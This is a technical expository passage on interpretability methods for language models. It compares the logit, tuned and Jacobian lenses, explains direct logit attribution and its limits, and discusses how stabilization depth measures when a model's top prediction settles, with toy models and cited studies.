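Gurnee and colleagues took the average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Averaging over many contexts is supposed to keep what a state generally disposes the model to say and remove effects specific to one sentence. They included later positions because a state can affect a word that the model won't produce until several tokens later. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the response at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the logit lens.

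This procedure doesn't fit the J-lens to the model's predictions, and the J-lens is bad at predicting them. On Sonnet 4.5, its readings were further from the final distribution than the logit lens's at most depths, while the tuned lens's were closest at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two of the sets, because the next token there was a period or a line break and the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token.

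So it makes little sense to call one of these lenses the most accurate without saying what it is supposed to find.

Like the other two lenses, the J-lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. On a transcript involving blackmail, the highest-ranked tokens included the fragments "black" and "ext", and a reader has to guess the rest. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which might begin "photoperiodism" or many other words. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that covers about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's states just before each word would naturally occur. It finds multi-token concepts, but in early layers it sometimes returns the answer prematurely, much as the tuned lens does.

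### What the average leaves out

A second limit comes from the averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that the average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, and show for four open models that it doesn't. Their theory describes which directions survive. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 in the state. The size of the averaged response to a push along $v$ is a product of three factors:

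$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the response in individual cases. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains after averaging over later token positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the share of this that remains after also averaging over contexts. Responses that point in different directions cancel. If a push along $v$ moves the output towards "yes" in half of all contexts and equally strongly towards "no" in the other half, $\rho_c(v)$ is zero and the lens can't show $v$, even though $v$ affects the output in every context.

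The J-lens therefore favors content that has a large effect, changes slowly from token to token and is used in the same way everywhere. A document's topic fits this description well, but a rule the prompt has just introduced may not. Ostrow and colleagues use "today is opposite day" as an example of something that changes how the model has to process everything else.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, reach a different interpretation. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state over the present and later positions, as a function of the state $h$ at layer $l$. If the states followed a normal distribution, a result in statistics known as Stein's lemma would give

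$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. On this account, the J-lens is also a kind of forecast, but of the average of everything still to come, of which the next token is only a small part.

Ostrow and colleagues object that the states of transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few components take enormous values. Yan and colleagues do estimate the error this causes, along with another from the curvature of $f$, and find in Qwen3-8B that both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. Their interpretation is therefore weakest in the early layers. They suggest that these errors also explain why J-lens readings are so noisy there. If so, an uninterpretable reading at an early layer is weak evidence that the layer contains nothing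 worth reading.

The choice of what to average also matters. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total response, so they tried building the lens from only the strongest pairs. An intermediate concept appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position with the top 20% of pairs, 16.5 with the top 1%, and 18.7 with the original lens. The layers at which a concept is visible therefore depend partly on how the researcher builds the lens, just as the depth at which a probe succeeds depends partly on the probe.

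### One state, three readings

We can work out all three lenses by hand in the toy model. Suppose the signal $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the veto flag $r$ is set in one prompt out of ten. We apply the lenses to the run with $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, which ends in A. After layer 2, this run has $u = -1$ and $v = 1$.

- The logit lens uses only $u$. The probability of A is $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%, so B comes first.
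- The tuned lens outputs the average result for prompts that reach this state. Nine out of ten have no veto and end with A at 88%. The tenth ends with A at 12%. The average is $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.12$, or about 80%, so A comes first.
- The Jacobian lens uses the effect of each coordinate on the final $u$. Raising $u$ by 1 raises the final $u$ by 1, and raising $v$ by 1 raises it by 3, through layer 3. The reading is $u + 3v = 2$, which gives A 88%.

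The same calculation at each layer gives these probabilities of A:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The logit lens first ranks A highest at layer 3, while the tuned and Jacobian lenses first do so at layer 1. The logit lens identifies the layer that writes A into the output. The other two identify the layer after which the last position has a state that normally leads to A. The Jacobian lens overshoots after layer 1 because layer 2 subtracts a constant 1 from $u$, and a derivative ignores constants.

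If we delete layer 3 but keep the tuned lens fitted to the intact model, the lens still gives A 80% after layer 1, although the model now outputs B. The early reading depended on layer 3 working as it does in the intact model. When the veto flag is set, all three lenses give misleading readings in a similar way, because the last position contains no information about the flag until layer 4.

Gurnee and colleagues give a real example in which the lenses produce different readings. Sonnet 4.5 answers the prompt with "red" after working out that the question is about Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards. The J-lens showed "color" in the lower part of its useful range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

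Taken literally, the tuned lens's output would mean that the model had its answer before it had identified the planet. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token is needed and then shows the most likely token of that kind. That seems plausible to me only to the extent that the prompt's wording already indicates that the answer is a color. Asking the same question about a planet of a different color would test this directly.

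### Words that are not the coming prediction

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are informative from about 38% to about 92% of the depth. Below that range they are mostly noise. Above it, in what Gurnee and colleagues call the "motor" layers, the readings turn to the token that the model is about to produce. The J-lens's top tokens almost never match the next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle layers and then jumps in the last few. In the middle range, the same word also tends to remain the top reading across neighboring positions, which suggests that it is not a prediction of the next token, since the next token usually changes from one position to the next.

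These boundaries could be artifacts of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use it. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' starting vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state at that position shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. Something in the model seems to change at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold readable content that the J-lens misses.

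Within the informative range, the top word can have several roles other than that of a candidate for the next token:

- It can be a step in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around 71% of the depth, 42 followed about eight points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.
- It can be something that the model is keeping in mind for another purpose. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word was "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word being copied.
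- It can be a plan for later. At the start of the second line of a couplet, the J-lens showed "fight", the rhyme with which the model would end that line.

The change in top word from 42 to 49 therefore doesn't show that the model revised its answer, because 42 was never its answer. For the same reason, the J-lens is a poor basis for measuring stabilization depth. Yan and colleagues counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the end of Qwen3-8B, had a J-lens top token that matched the next word of the text. The average was 0.94 layers, including positions where the model itself would have predicted something else.

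A word's presence in a reading doesn't show that the model is using it, either. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" among its J-lens readings whether it had to name the language or just continue the text. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it evidently had some record of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when it was asked how long the line was.

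### Lens and probe on the same states

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares probing, covered in the previous section, with the logit lens on analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B. The probe was a linear classifier trained on each layer's states to pick the correct option. The probability that each method gave the correct option rose with depth, but the probe's typically rose earlier.

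Minegishi and colleagues attribute the lag to a mismatch between early states and the final unembedding. Part of the lag may simply be due to the probe distinguishing only among the options, whereas a logit lens spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. The correct option can therefore score higher than the other options and still have a low probability because an unrelated token scores higher. Comparing logit differences between the options would remove this effect.

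If a gap remained, it could have two explanations. The early layers might already favor the correct option, but in coordinates that the logit lens decodes incorrectly. Or they might contain the information needed to choose it, as $v$ does in the toy model, while a later layer turns that information into a higher logit for the answer. A probe would succeed early in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know what each later layer adds to the answer's logit.

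## Which layers write the answer into the output

The state after a layer contains that layer's addition and everything earlier layers wrote. Probes and lenses take the whole state as input, so they don't show how much a single layer contributed. But the residual stream is a sum, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, so we can compute each addition's effect on the final scores separately. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

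### Splitting the logit difference

At the last position, the final state is the starting vector plus the output of every attention block $a_l$ and every MLP block $m_l$:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

In most recent models, the final normalization divides this vector by its root mean square, $\sigma(h_L)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Let $\gamma$ be the vector of these constants, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the unembedding's columns for tokens A and B. The logit difference is then

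$$z_A - z_B = \frac{h_L \cdot d}{\sigma(h_L)}, \qquad d = \gamma \odot (w_A - w_B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The direction $d$ depends only on the weights and the choice of tokens, so it is the same for every prompt. Substituting the sum for $h_L$ gives one term for each component $c$:

$$z_A - z_B = \sum_c \Delta_c, \qquad \Delta_c = \frac{c \cdot d}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

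The component wrote towards A if $\Delta_c$ is positive and towards B if it is negative. We can split an attention block's term further into one term per head, and an MLP block's into one per neuron. GPT-2's normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a constant vector. The subtraction splits across components in the same way, and the constant vector contributes one more term.

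Here is an invented model with three layers and a final scale of 10. To keep the table short, each layer's attention and MLP outputs are added together.

| Component | $c \cdot d$ | Contribution $\Delta_c$ | Running sum | Scale of the state so far | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting vector | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| layer 1 | +3 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| layer 2 | +18 | +1.8 | 2.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
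| layer 3 | −5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 |

Layer 2 writes most of the answer, layer 3 writes against it, and the model ends with A ahead by 1.5.

The last column is the logit difference that a logit lens would show after each layer. The lens uses the same running sum but divides by the scale of the intermediate state instead of the final one:

$$\text{lens}_l = \frac{\sigma(h_L)}{\sigma(h_l)} \sum_{c \text{ up to layer } l} \Delta_c$$

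Because the scales are positive, rescaling changes the size of the lead but never which of the two tokens leads. In the table, the lens reading falls from 4.0 to 1.5 at layer 3. Layer 3's write accounts for only 0.5 of that drop, and the growth of the scale accounts for the other 2.0. Subtracting successive lens readings would therefore overstate what layer 3 wrote by a factor of five. This matters in practice because the residual vector usually gets longer with depth. Csordás and colleagues found that its length grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B.

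A component can also raise or lower all logits by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that this shift cancels in a logit difference. For a single token's logit, the paper removes the shift by subtracting the average over the vocabulary.

The terms add up in logits but not in probabilities. A contribution of +1 raises A's share of the two tokens' combined probability from 50% to 73% if the tokens were tied, but only from 95% to 98% if A already led by 3. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits the change in probability exactly, but among chosen layers along one path through the network. Direct logit attribution can assign logit contributions to individual heads and MLP blocks.

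A layer with a small term can still make large writes that mostly cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), one token's logit was 4.31 higher than another's, and the terms added up to within 0.04 of that difference. The final layer's term was only +0.7, because features related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5 and other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, offset most of it.

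### What the fixed scale leaves out

Direct logit attribution uses the normalization scale from the actual run. Removing a component would change that scale, so $\Delta_c$ generally differs from the effect of removing $c$ from the final state. Suppose a component is half of the final vector, $c = h_L/2$, and the logit difference is 2. The component's term is then 1. If we subtract the component, the remaining vector points in the same direction and normalization restores its length, so the logit difference is still 2.

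This happens because the output depends on the direction of the final vector, not its length. *READ* (2026) found that in a video classifier, 32–44% of the direction used for attribution lay along the residual stream. A write along the stream can therefore receive attribution credit in this classifier even though it only changes the vector's length.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of the discrepancy. They took the final vector $r$ of GPT-2 Small, subtracted one attention head's output $c$, and recomputed the logits:

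$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{Norm}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{Norm}(r-c)\,W_U$$

They compared this direct effect with the head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit, over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval of 30–66%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the scale, which removed the gap but made predictions slightly worse. The 49% applies to single logits. The gap may be smaller for logit differences, because any error that affects both tokens equally would cancel.

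The entropy neurons described in the first section work almost entirely through the scale. They make a model less confident by lengthening the residual vector. Earlier researchers had named them after entropy, the measure of how spread out the output probabilities are. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues noticed that these neurons' output weights were unusually large but had little effect on any particular logit. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons presumably had some use.

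In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps those dimensions to nearly zero. Researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the final scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for the six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect.

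Entropy neurons can have a large effect on confidence. When GPT-2 Small read 100 tokens repeated once, it became very confident during the second copy. When the researchers prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its average from the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. In the version with a constant scale, replacing the activations of its three strongest entropy neurons with their averages had no effect on the loss. Direct logit attribution would give such neurons a score near zero, which correctly reflects their effect on the choice between two tokens but understates their effect on the probability of either.

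### Direct and indirect effects

A component can be essential to the answer even if its term is exactly zero. In the toy model with $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, the four layers contribute 0, −1, +3 and 0 to the logit difference. Layer 1 contributes nothing directly because it writes only to $v$, which the unembedding does not read. But layer 3 computes its +3 from $v$, so if we delete layer 1, layer 3 writes nothing and the model outputs B. Layer 1 therefore has an indirect effect of 3 on the logit difference.

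*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) separated the two kinds of effect in GPT-2 Small. One of its prompts was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

To isolate an attention head's direct effect, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. These paths can still pass through later MLP blocks, so this "direct" effect is broader than the one measured by direct logit attribution. Only a few heads in the last three of the model's 12 layers had a large effect. Three of them attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output, while two others lower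 the name's logit.

The full mechanism that Wang and colleagues identified has 26 heads, many of which write little or nothing directly into the output. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. They can affect the last position's logits only through later heads that use their output. Others work at the last position and steer the copying heads away from "John". An attribution that counts only direct contributions to the logits would find the copying heads but miss the heads that determine which name they copy.

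Some of what a layer writes never reaches the output because later components erase it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model. A head in the first layer adds a vector that remains in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together remove about 91% of it. Direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a large score and the later heads a large opposite score, which on average cancels about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

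Janiak and colleagues then chose prompts on which this head seemed to help, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed preference for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The head was writing much the same thing whatever the prompt, like layer 2 of the toy model. The same test greatly changed the scores of four other heads that attribution ranked highly. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers helps to remove such false credit, because a constant push helps some answers and hurts others.

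Partial cancellation seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the similarity between the outputs of different blocks in many open models. MLP outputs tended to point against the outputs of earlier MLP and attention blocks, and attention outputs against those of earlier MLP blocks. A layer can therefore have a positive term even if later layers cancel what it wrote. The sum of all terms is correct, but individual terms can be much larger than their lasting effect.

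### Late writing in a small transformer

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Mark Oskin examined which layers of a network write towards the output. He trained nine copies of a 12-layer model with about 125 million parameters, similar in size to GPT-2 Small, on the same 8.9 billion tokens of web text, each from a different random seed. Five trained successfully, and the main results are averages over those five.

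Oskin passed each block's output through the final normalization and unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the scores point in the same direction as the final logits, and 90° means they have no component in that direction. Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° at every depth. MLP outputs were at about 85° through most of the network, but their angle fell to about 55° over the last four layers.

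Direct logit attribution gave a consistent result. The last few MLP blocks contributed almost all of the final answer's logit, with about a third coming from the last one. Attention and the starting vector contributed almost nothing. These blocks can produce the answer despite an angle of 55° because the parts of their outputs that point towards the answer add up, while the remaining parts promote different tokens at different layers and mostly cancel.

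The model writes the answer into the output late, which agrees with the stabilization depths in the first section. Those depths averaged 9.2, with layers numbered from 0 to 11, and about 84% of positions stabilized in the last four layers.

The answer could arrive this late because earlier layers built it in other coordinates and later layers only rotate it into those the unembedding uses, or because the later layers add something new. A lens can't distinguish these, because either process could produce the same final state. Oskin looked for the single rotation that best turns the states at the start of the last four layers into the states at the end. It accounted for only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state pointed in directions that no rotation of the earlier state supplied. The vectors also became 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation preserves length. To test the method,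 Oskin inserted a real rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it perfectly.

So these models write the answer by addition, but a new direction need not carry new information. In the toy model, layer 3 adds $3v$ to $u$ and leaves $v$ unchanged. The state gains a component along a new direction, but that component comes entirely from the signal already in $v$. Oskin's result therefore doesn't show that the late MLP blocks compute the answer themselves.

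Oskin also suggests that attention stays away from the output directions because it averages vectors from several positions. If those vectors contained predictions of the next token at each position, averaging would mix the predictions together. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages (the values) towards the output directions. A 10° rotation increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20° rotation 84 times as much. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of an average, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

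This is good evidence that mixing output-aligned values does damage. It doesn't explain why MLP outputs in the earlier layers are just as far from the output directions, since MLP blocks don't mix information across positions. Oskin suggests that MLP blocks write far from the output directions because the content they use is already there, and acknowledges that the broader explanation is an inference.

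Oskin also used a training penalty to force the state after every layer to point towards the final prediction. Six of fifteen runs produced usable models with nearly normal benchmark scores, but attribution showed that these models wrote their answers in a very different way from ordinary models. The MLP blocks' total contribution to the answer's logit was +9,103, compared with +255 in the ordinary models, and the attention blocks offset most of this by contributing −8,113.

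These results come from one architecture, one small size and one training corpus. Excluding the four failed runs probably doesn't explain why the writing appears late, because their MLP outputs also turned towards the prediction in the last layers. Averaging over ordinary text is a more serious limit. GPT-2 Small has the same number of layers and heads as these models, yet Wang and colleagues found attention heads in it that write the answer directly when it is a name in the prompt. An average over all tokens can easily hide heads that matter for particular tasks, especially if other heads write in the opposite direction.

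In at least some larger models, writing the answer is also spread across several late MLP blocks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied mathematical problems on which five models write a wrong plus or minus sign. Removing a single attention head never reduced the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.46 logits. Removing a single MLP block reduced it by at most 0.63 logits, except in Llama, where the reduction reached 3.46. Removing a selected set of late MLP blocks together reduced the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models, more than removing any of 40 comparable random sets did. But other components may compensate when one is missing, so the small effects of single removals don't prove that each block wrote little.

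### The second half of a large model

An angle alone doesn't determine how much a block writes. If $\theta_c$ is the angle between a block's output and $d$, the block's term is

$$\Delta_c = \frac{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert \cos\theta_c}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

so its length matters just as much. Csordás and colleagues measured lengths in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the residual vector it joined. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, above all for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

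They also compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the existing vector. The first layer's addition was nearly perpendicular to it. The next layers had mostly positive similarity, but the rest of the first half tended to write against the existing vector, which suggests that those layers were erasing information. Around the middle, the similarity abruptly became positive again. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing existing features to strengthening them. However, the part of an addition that points along the existing vector only makes that vector longer, and the next normalization undoes this. Neither measurement uses the output directions, so these results alone can't show which layers write the answer.

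Skipping layers gives more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt with and without one layer's addition and measured the change in later layers' additions and in the output probabilities. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added, while skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the current predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important adjustments to the output that depend little on one another.

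In a second version, they skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half now made almost no difference, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is inevitable because a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in a subsequent layer. The last layer's output therefore can't influence later tokens, except through the choice of the next token. But layer 45 of 80 still has 35 layers above it that could carry its output to later tokens, and its influence on them is already very small. This suggests that most of what the second half writes is specific to the current prediction.

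The average depth of the influential layers didn't increase with difficulty when Csordás and colleagues compared competition problems of different difficulty and factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples at each level. An increase would have suggested that the drop comes later when the model needs more layers to work out the answer. The result doesn't rule out step-by-step computation, since a model could carry out its steps in the same layers every time, and the lens readings from Claude Opus 4.5 in the previous section did show intermediate results in sequence. Most of the other measurements on Llama 3.1 70B used only ten math word problems, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact layer at which it changes.

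### Writes against the answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of "Mary" protect the model against being confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the prompt, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favor another "love". The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more likely.

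McDougall and colleagues tested this account by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. The reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution. In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helped the model most, 80% were cases of copy suppression. So a head that writes against the right answer on one task can improve predictions overall.

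What the suppressing head writes depends on what earlier components have written into the output. When the copying heads write "Mary" more strongly, the suppressing head writes more strongly against it, so the copying heads' net effect is smaller than their direct terms alone.

Late suppression might also explain some wrong answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models were right only slightly more often than chance. Yet at most layers, linear probes at the end of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy on words that hadn't appeared in training.

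Datta and colleagues then used a logit lens to track how much more probable the model's wrong answer was than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP block, 9 at the final attention block and 8 at the final MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP block. They conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

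The evidence for suppression is weaker than these figures suggest. The lens analysis used only about 100 prompts per model, and the model got all of them wrong, so the wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some layer. The probability gap between the two answers can also grow when no layer writes against the right answer. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and "2" a probability of 1%, and a later layer raises them to 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 30, but the logit difference is unchanged.

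Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" almost regardless of the word. A late block that always favors "1" would produce the same readings, and it would help whenever the count is 1. Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was also below 80% at the last position of the prompt, so some of the information may never reach that position in a usable form. A better test would measure how much each late block contributes to the logit difference, on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Datta and colleagues did use a logit difference when they copied activations between runs, and found that one late attention head in Qwen consistently worked against the correct answer.

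Other models also have a constant push of this kind. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they change the logit difference between a common and a rare word, so direct logit attribution detects them. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common words and raises those of rare ones, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common words too often. When it lowers the logit of a correct answer that is a common word, its negative term reflects the word's frequency rather than anything about the question.

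Attention and MLP blocks can also have opposite effects on a word's logit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. In the last layers, the attention blocks' contributions to that word's logit became negative. The MLP blocks' contributions stayed positive with or without the instruction, and grew sharply towards layer 27.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the hypothesis that MLP blocks in layers 28–35 of its model lower the wrong answer. The researchers copied each MLP block's output from one run into another. They measured the log-probabilities of the two answers separately, because a logit difference grows by the same amount whether the right answer rises or the wrong one falls. The strongest contributions came from layers 27, 28 and 31, and all three raised the right answer's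 log-probability more than they lowered the wrong one's.

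## When the leading candidate stops changing

A late block can raise or lower the leading token's logit by several units without changing which token leads. Someone who only wants to know the model's top choice can ignore such changes and look for the layer after which the leading token stays the same. That layer is the stabilization depth, and finding it takes only a lens and one forward pass.

### Three ways to date a prediction

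Let $\hat{y}_l$ be a lens's top token after layer $l$, and $\hat{y}_L$ the model's final prediction. The stabilization depth is

$$s = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_L \text{ for every } k \ge l\,\}$$

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *When Does Depth Help?* and point out that the quantity is retrospective, meaning that it can be computed only after the model has run to the end.

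Researchers also report the layer where the final token first leads, which may be earlier:

$$f = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}_l = \hat{y}_L\,\}$$

A third measure uses ranks averaged over many questions. If $\bar{r}_l$ is the average rank of the final answer after layer $l$, with 1 for the top rank, the layer of steepest improvement is

$$j = \arg\max_l \,(\bar{r}_{l-1} - \bar{r}_l)$$

All three differ in this invented run with eight layers and four possible answers:

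| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the final answer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final answer's rank improves most at layer 3, although another answer still leads there. The final answer first leads at layer 4, loses the lead at layer 5, then regains it at layer 6 and keeps it through the last layer, so the stabilization depth is 6.

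The candidate that eventually wins can first take the lead for an unrelated reason. In the toy model with $s = +1$ and $r = 1$, B first leads because of layer 2's constant push but wins because of the veto flag.

Stabilization depth does not account for the size of the lead. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny write in the last layer can swap their order. The stabilization depth is then $L$, even if the model had ruled out every other token much earlier.

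### What leads before the answer does

Gupta and colleagues found that very common words dominate a tuned lens's early readings. They also measured how often the leading candidate in an early layer matches the final prediction, depending on how frequent the token is. Their tests used Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and four models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, when the first layer's leading candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens, it differed from the final prediction about 80% of the time. For candidates outside the hundred most frequent tokens, the figure was close to 100%.

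Common words survive more often at least partly by coincidence, because a lens that favors them whatever the passage will sometimes be right.

This probably explains part of the difference between types of words. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first took the lead at about layer 5 of 32 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first took the lead at around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues also measured the last time each token moved into first place, which corresponds to stabilization, and found the same general pattern.

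The layer at which a token first becomes the top candidate also depends on its position in the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", first became the top candidate at about layers 27, 20 and 12. "City" is easy to predict once the text contains "New York". Single-token answers first became the top candidate at about layer 15, so the first token of a longer answer seems to need the most layers.

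However, these averages come from different sets of prompts (409 for the first of three tokens and 924 for the third) and include only correct answers. When the models answered incorrectly, multi-token answers did not take more layers on average than single-token ones.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the letters A to D rose into the top ranks during the first half of the network. In the second half, the top-ranked letter changed between layers, with A leading somewhat more often in the middle layers. An experiment that copied states from one task to another supports the view that the models first collect the options and then choose one. But the lens placed the change between these stages too late in Llama3-8B on one task, where "neutral" ranked among the top tokens although it wasn't an option.

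On a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", Pythia-6.9B on average defaulted to "positive" until the last layer. That default alone would tend to give "positive" an earlier stabilization depth than "negative".

### A steepest layer always exists

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes a stronger claim, that each model settles multiple-choice answers at a particular layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal applied a logit lens to four instruction-tuned models and ranked only the option letters. Their Hard Decision Layer is $j$, and they describe it as the point after which the ranking is stable. These are their results for 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

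| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy just before it | Accuracy at it | Accuracy at the output | Average rank of the final answer at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 |

The description fits Qwen well. An average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the final answer already led on 99 of them.

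It doesn't fit Llama. The final answers had an average rank of 1.52 across 100 questions, so they were a total of 52 places below the top. Each can be at most three places below, so a different option must have led on at least 18 questions. On the harder exam MMLU-Pro, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97, so a different option led on at least 33 of the 100 questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 45% at that layer to 59% at the output.

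The definition always yields a layer, because any sequence of average ranks has a largest improvement, even if the ranks improve steadily apart from some noise. The average also hides differences between questions. Suppose the final answer jumps from third place to first at layer 10 on 40 questions, and makes the same jump at layers 15, 20 and 25 on 20 questions each. The method would pick layer 10, although a different option still leads at that layer on the other 60 questions. The stabilization depths of individual questions would show whether most of them settle together.

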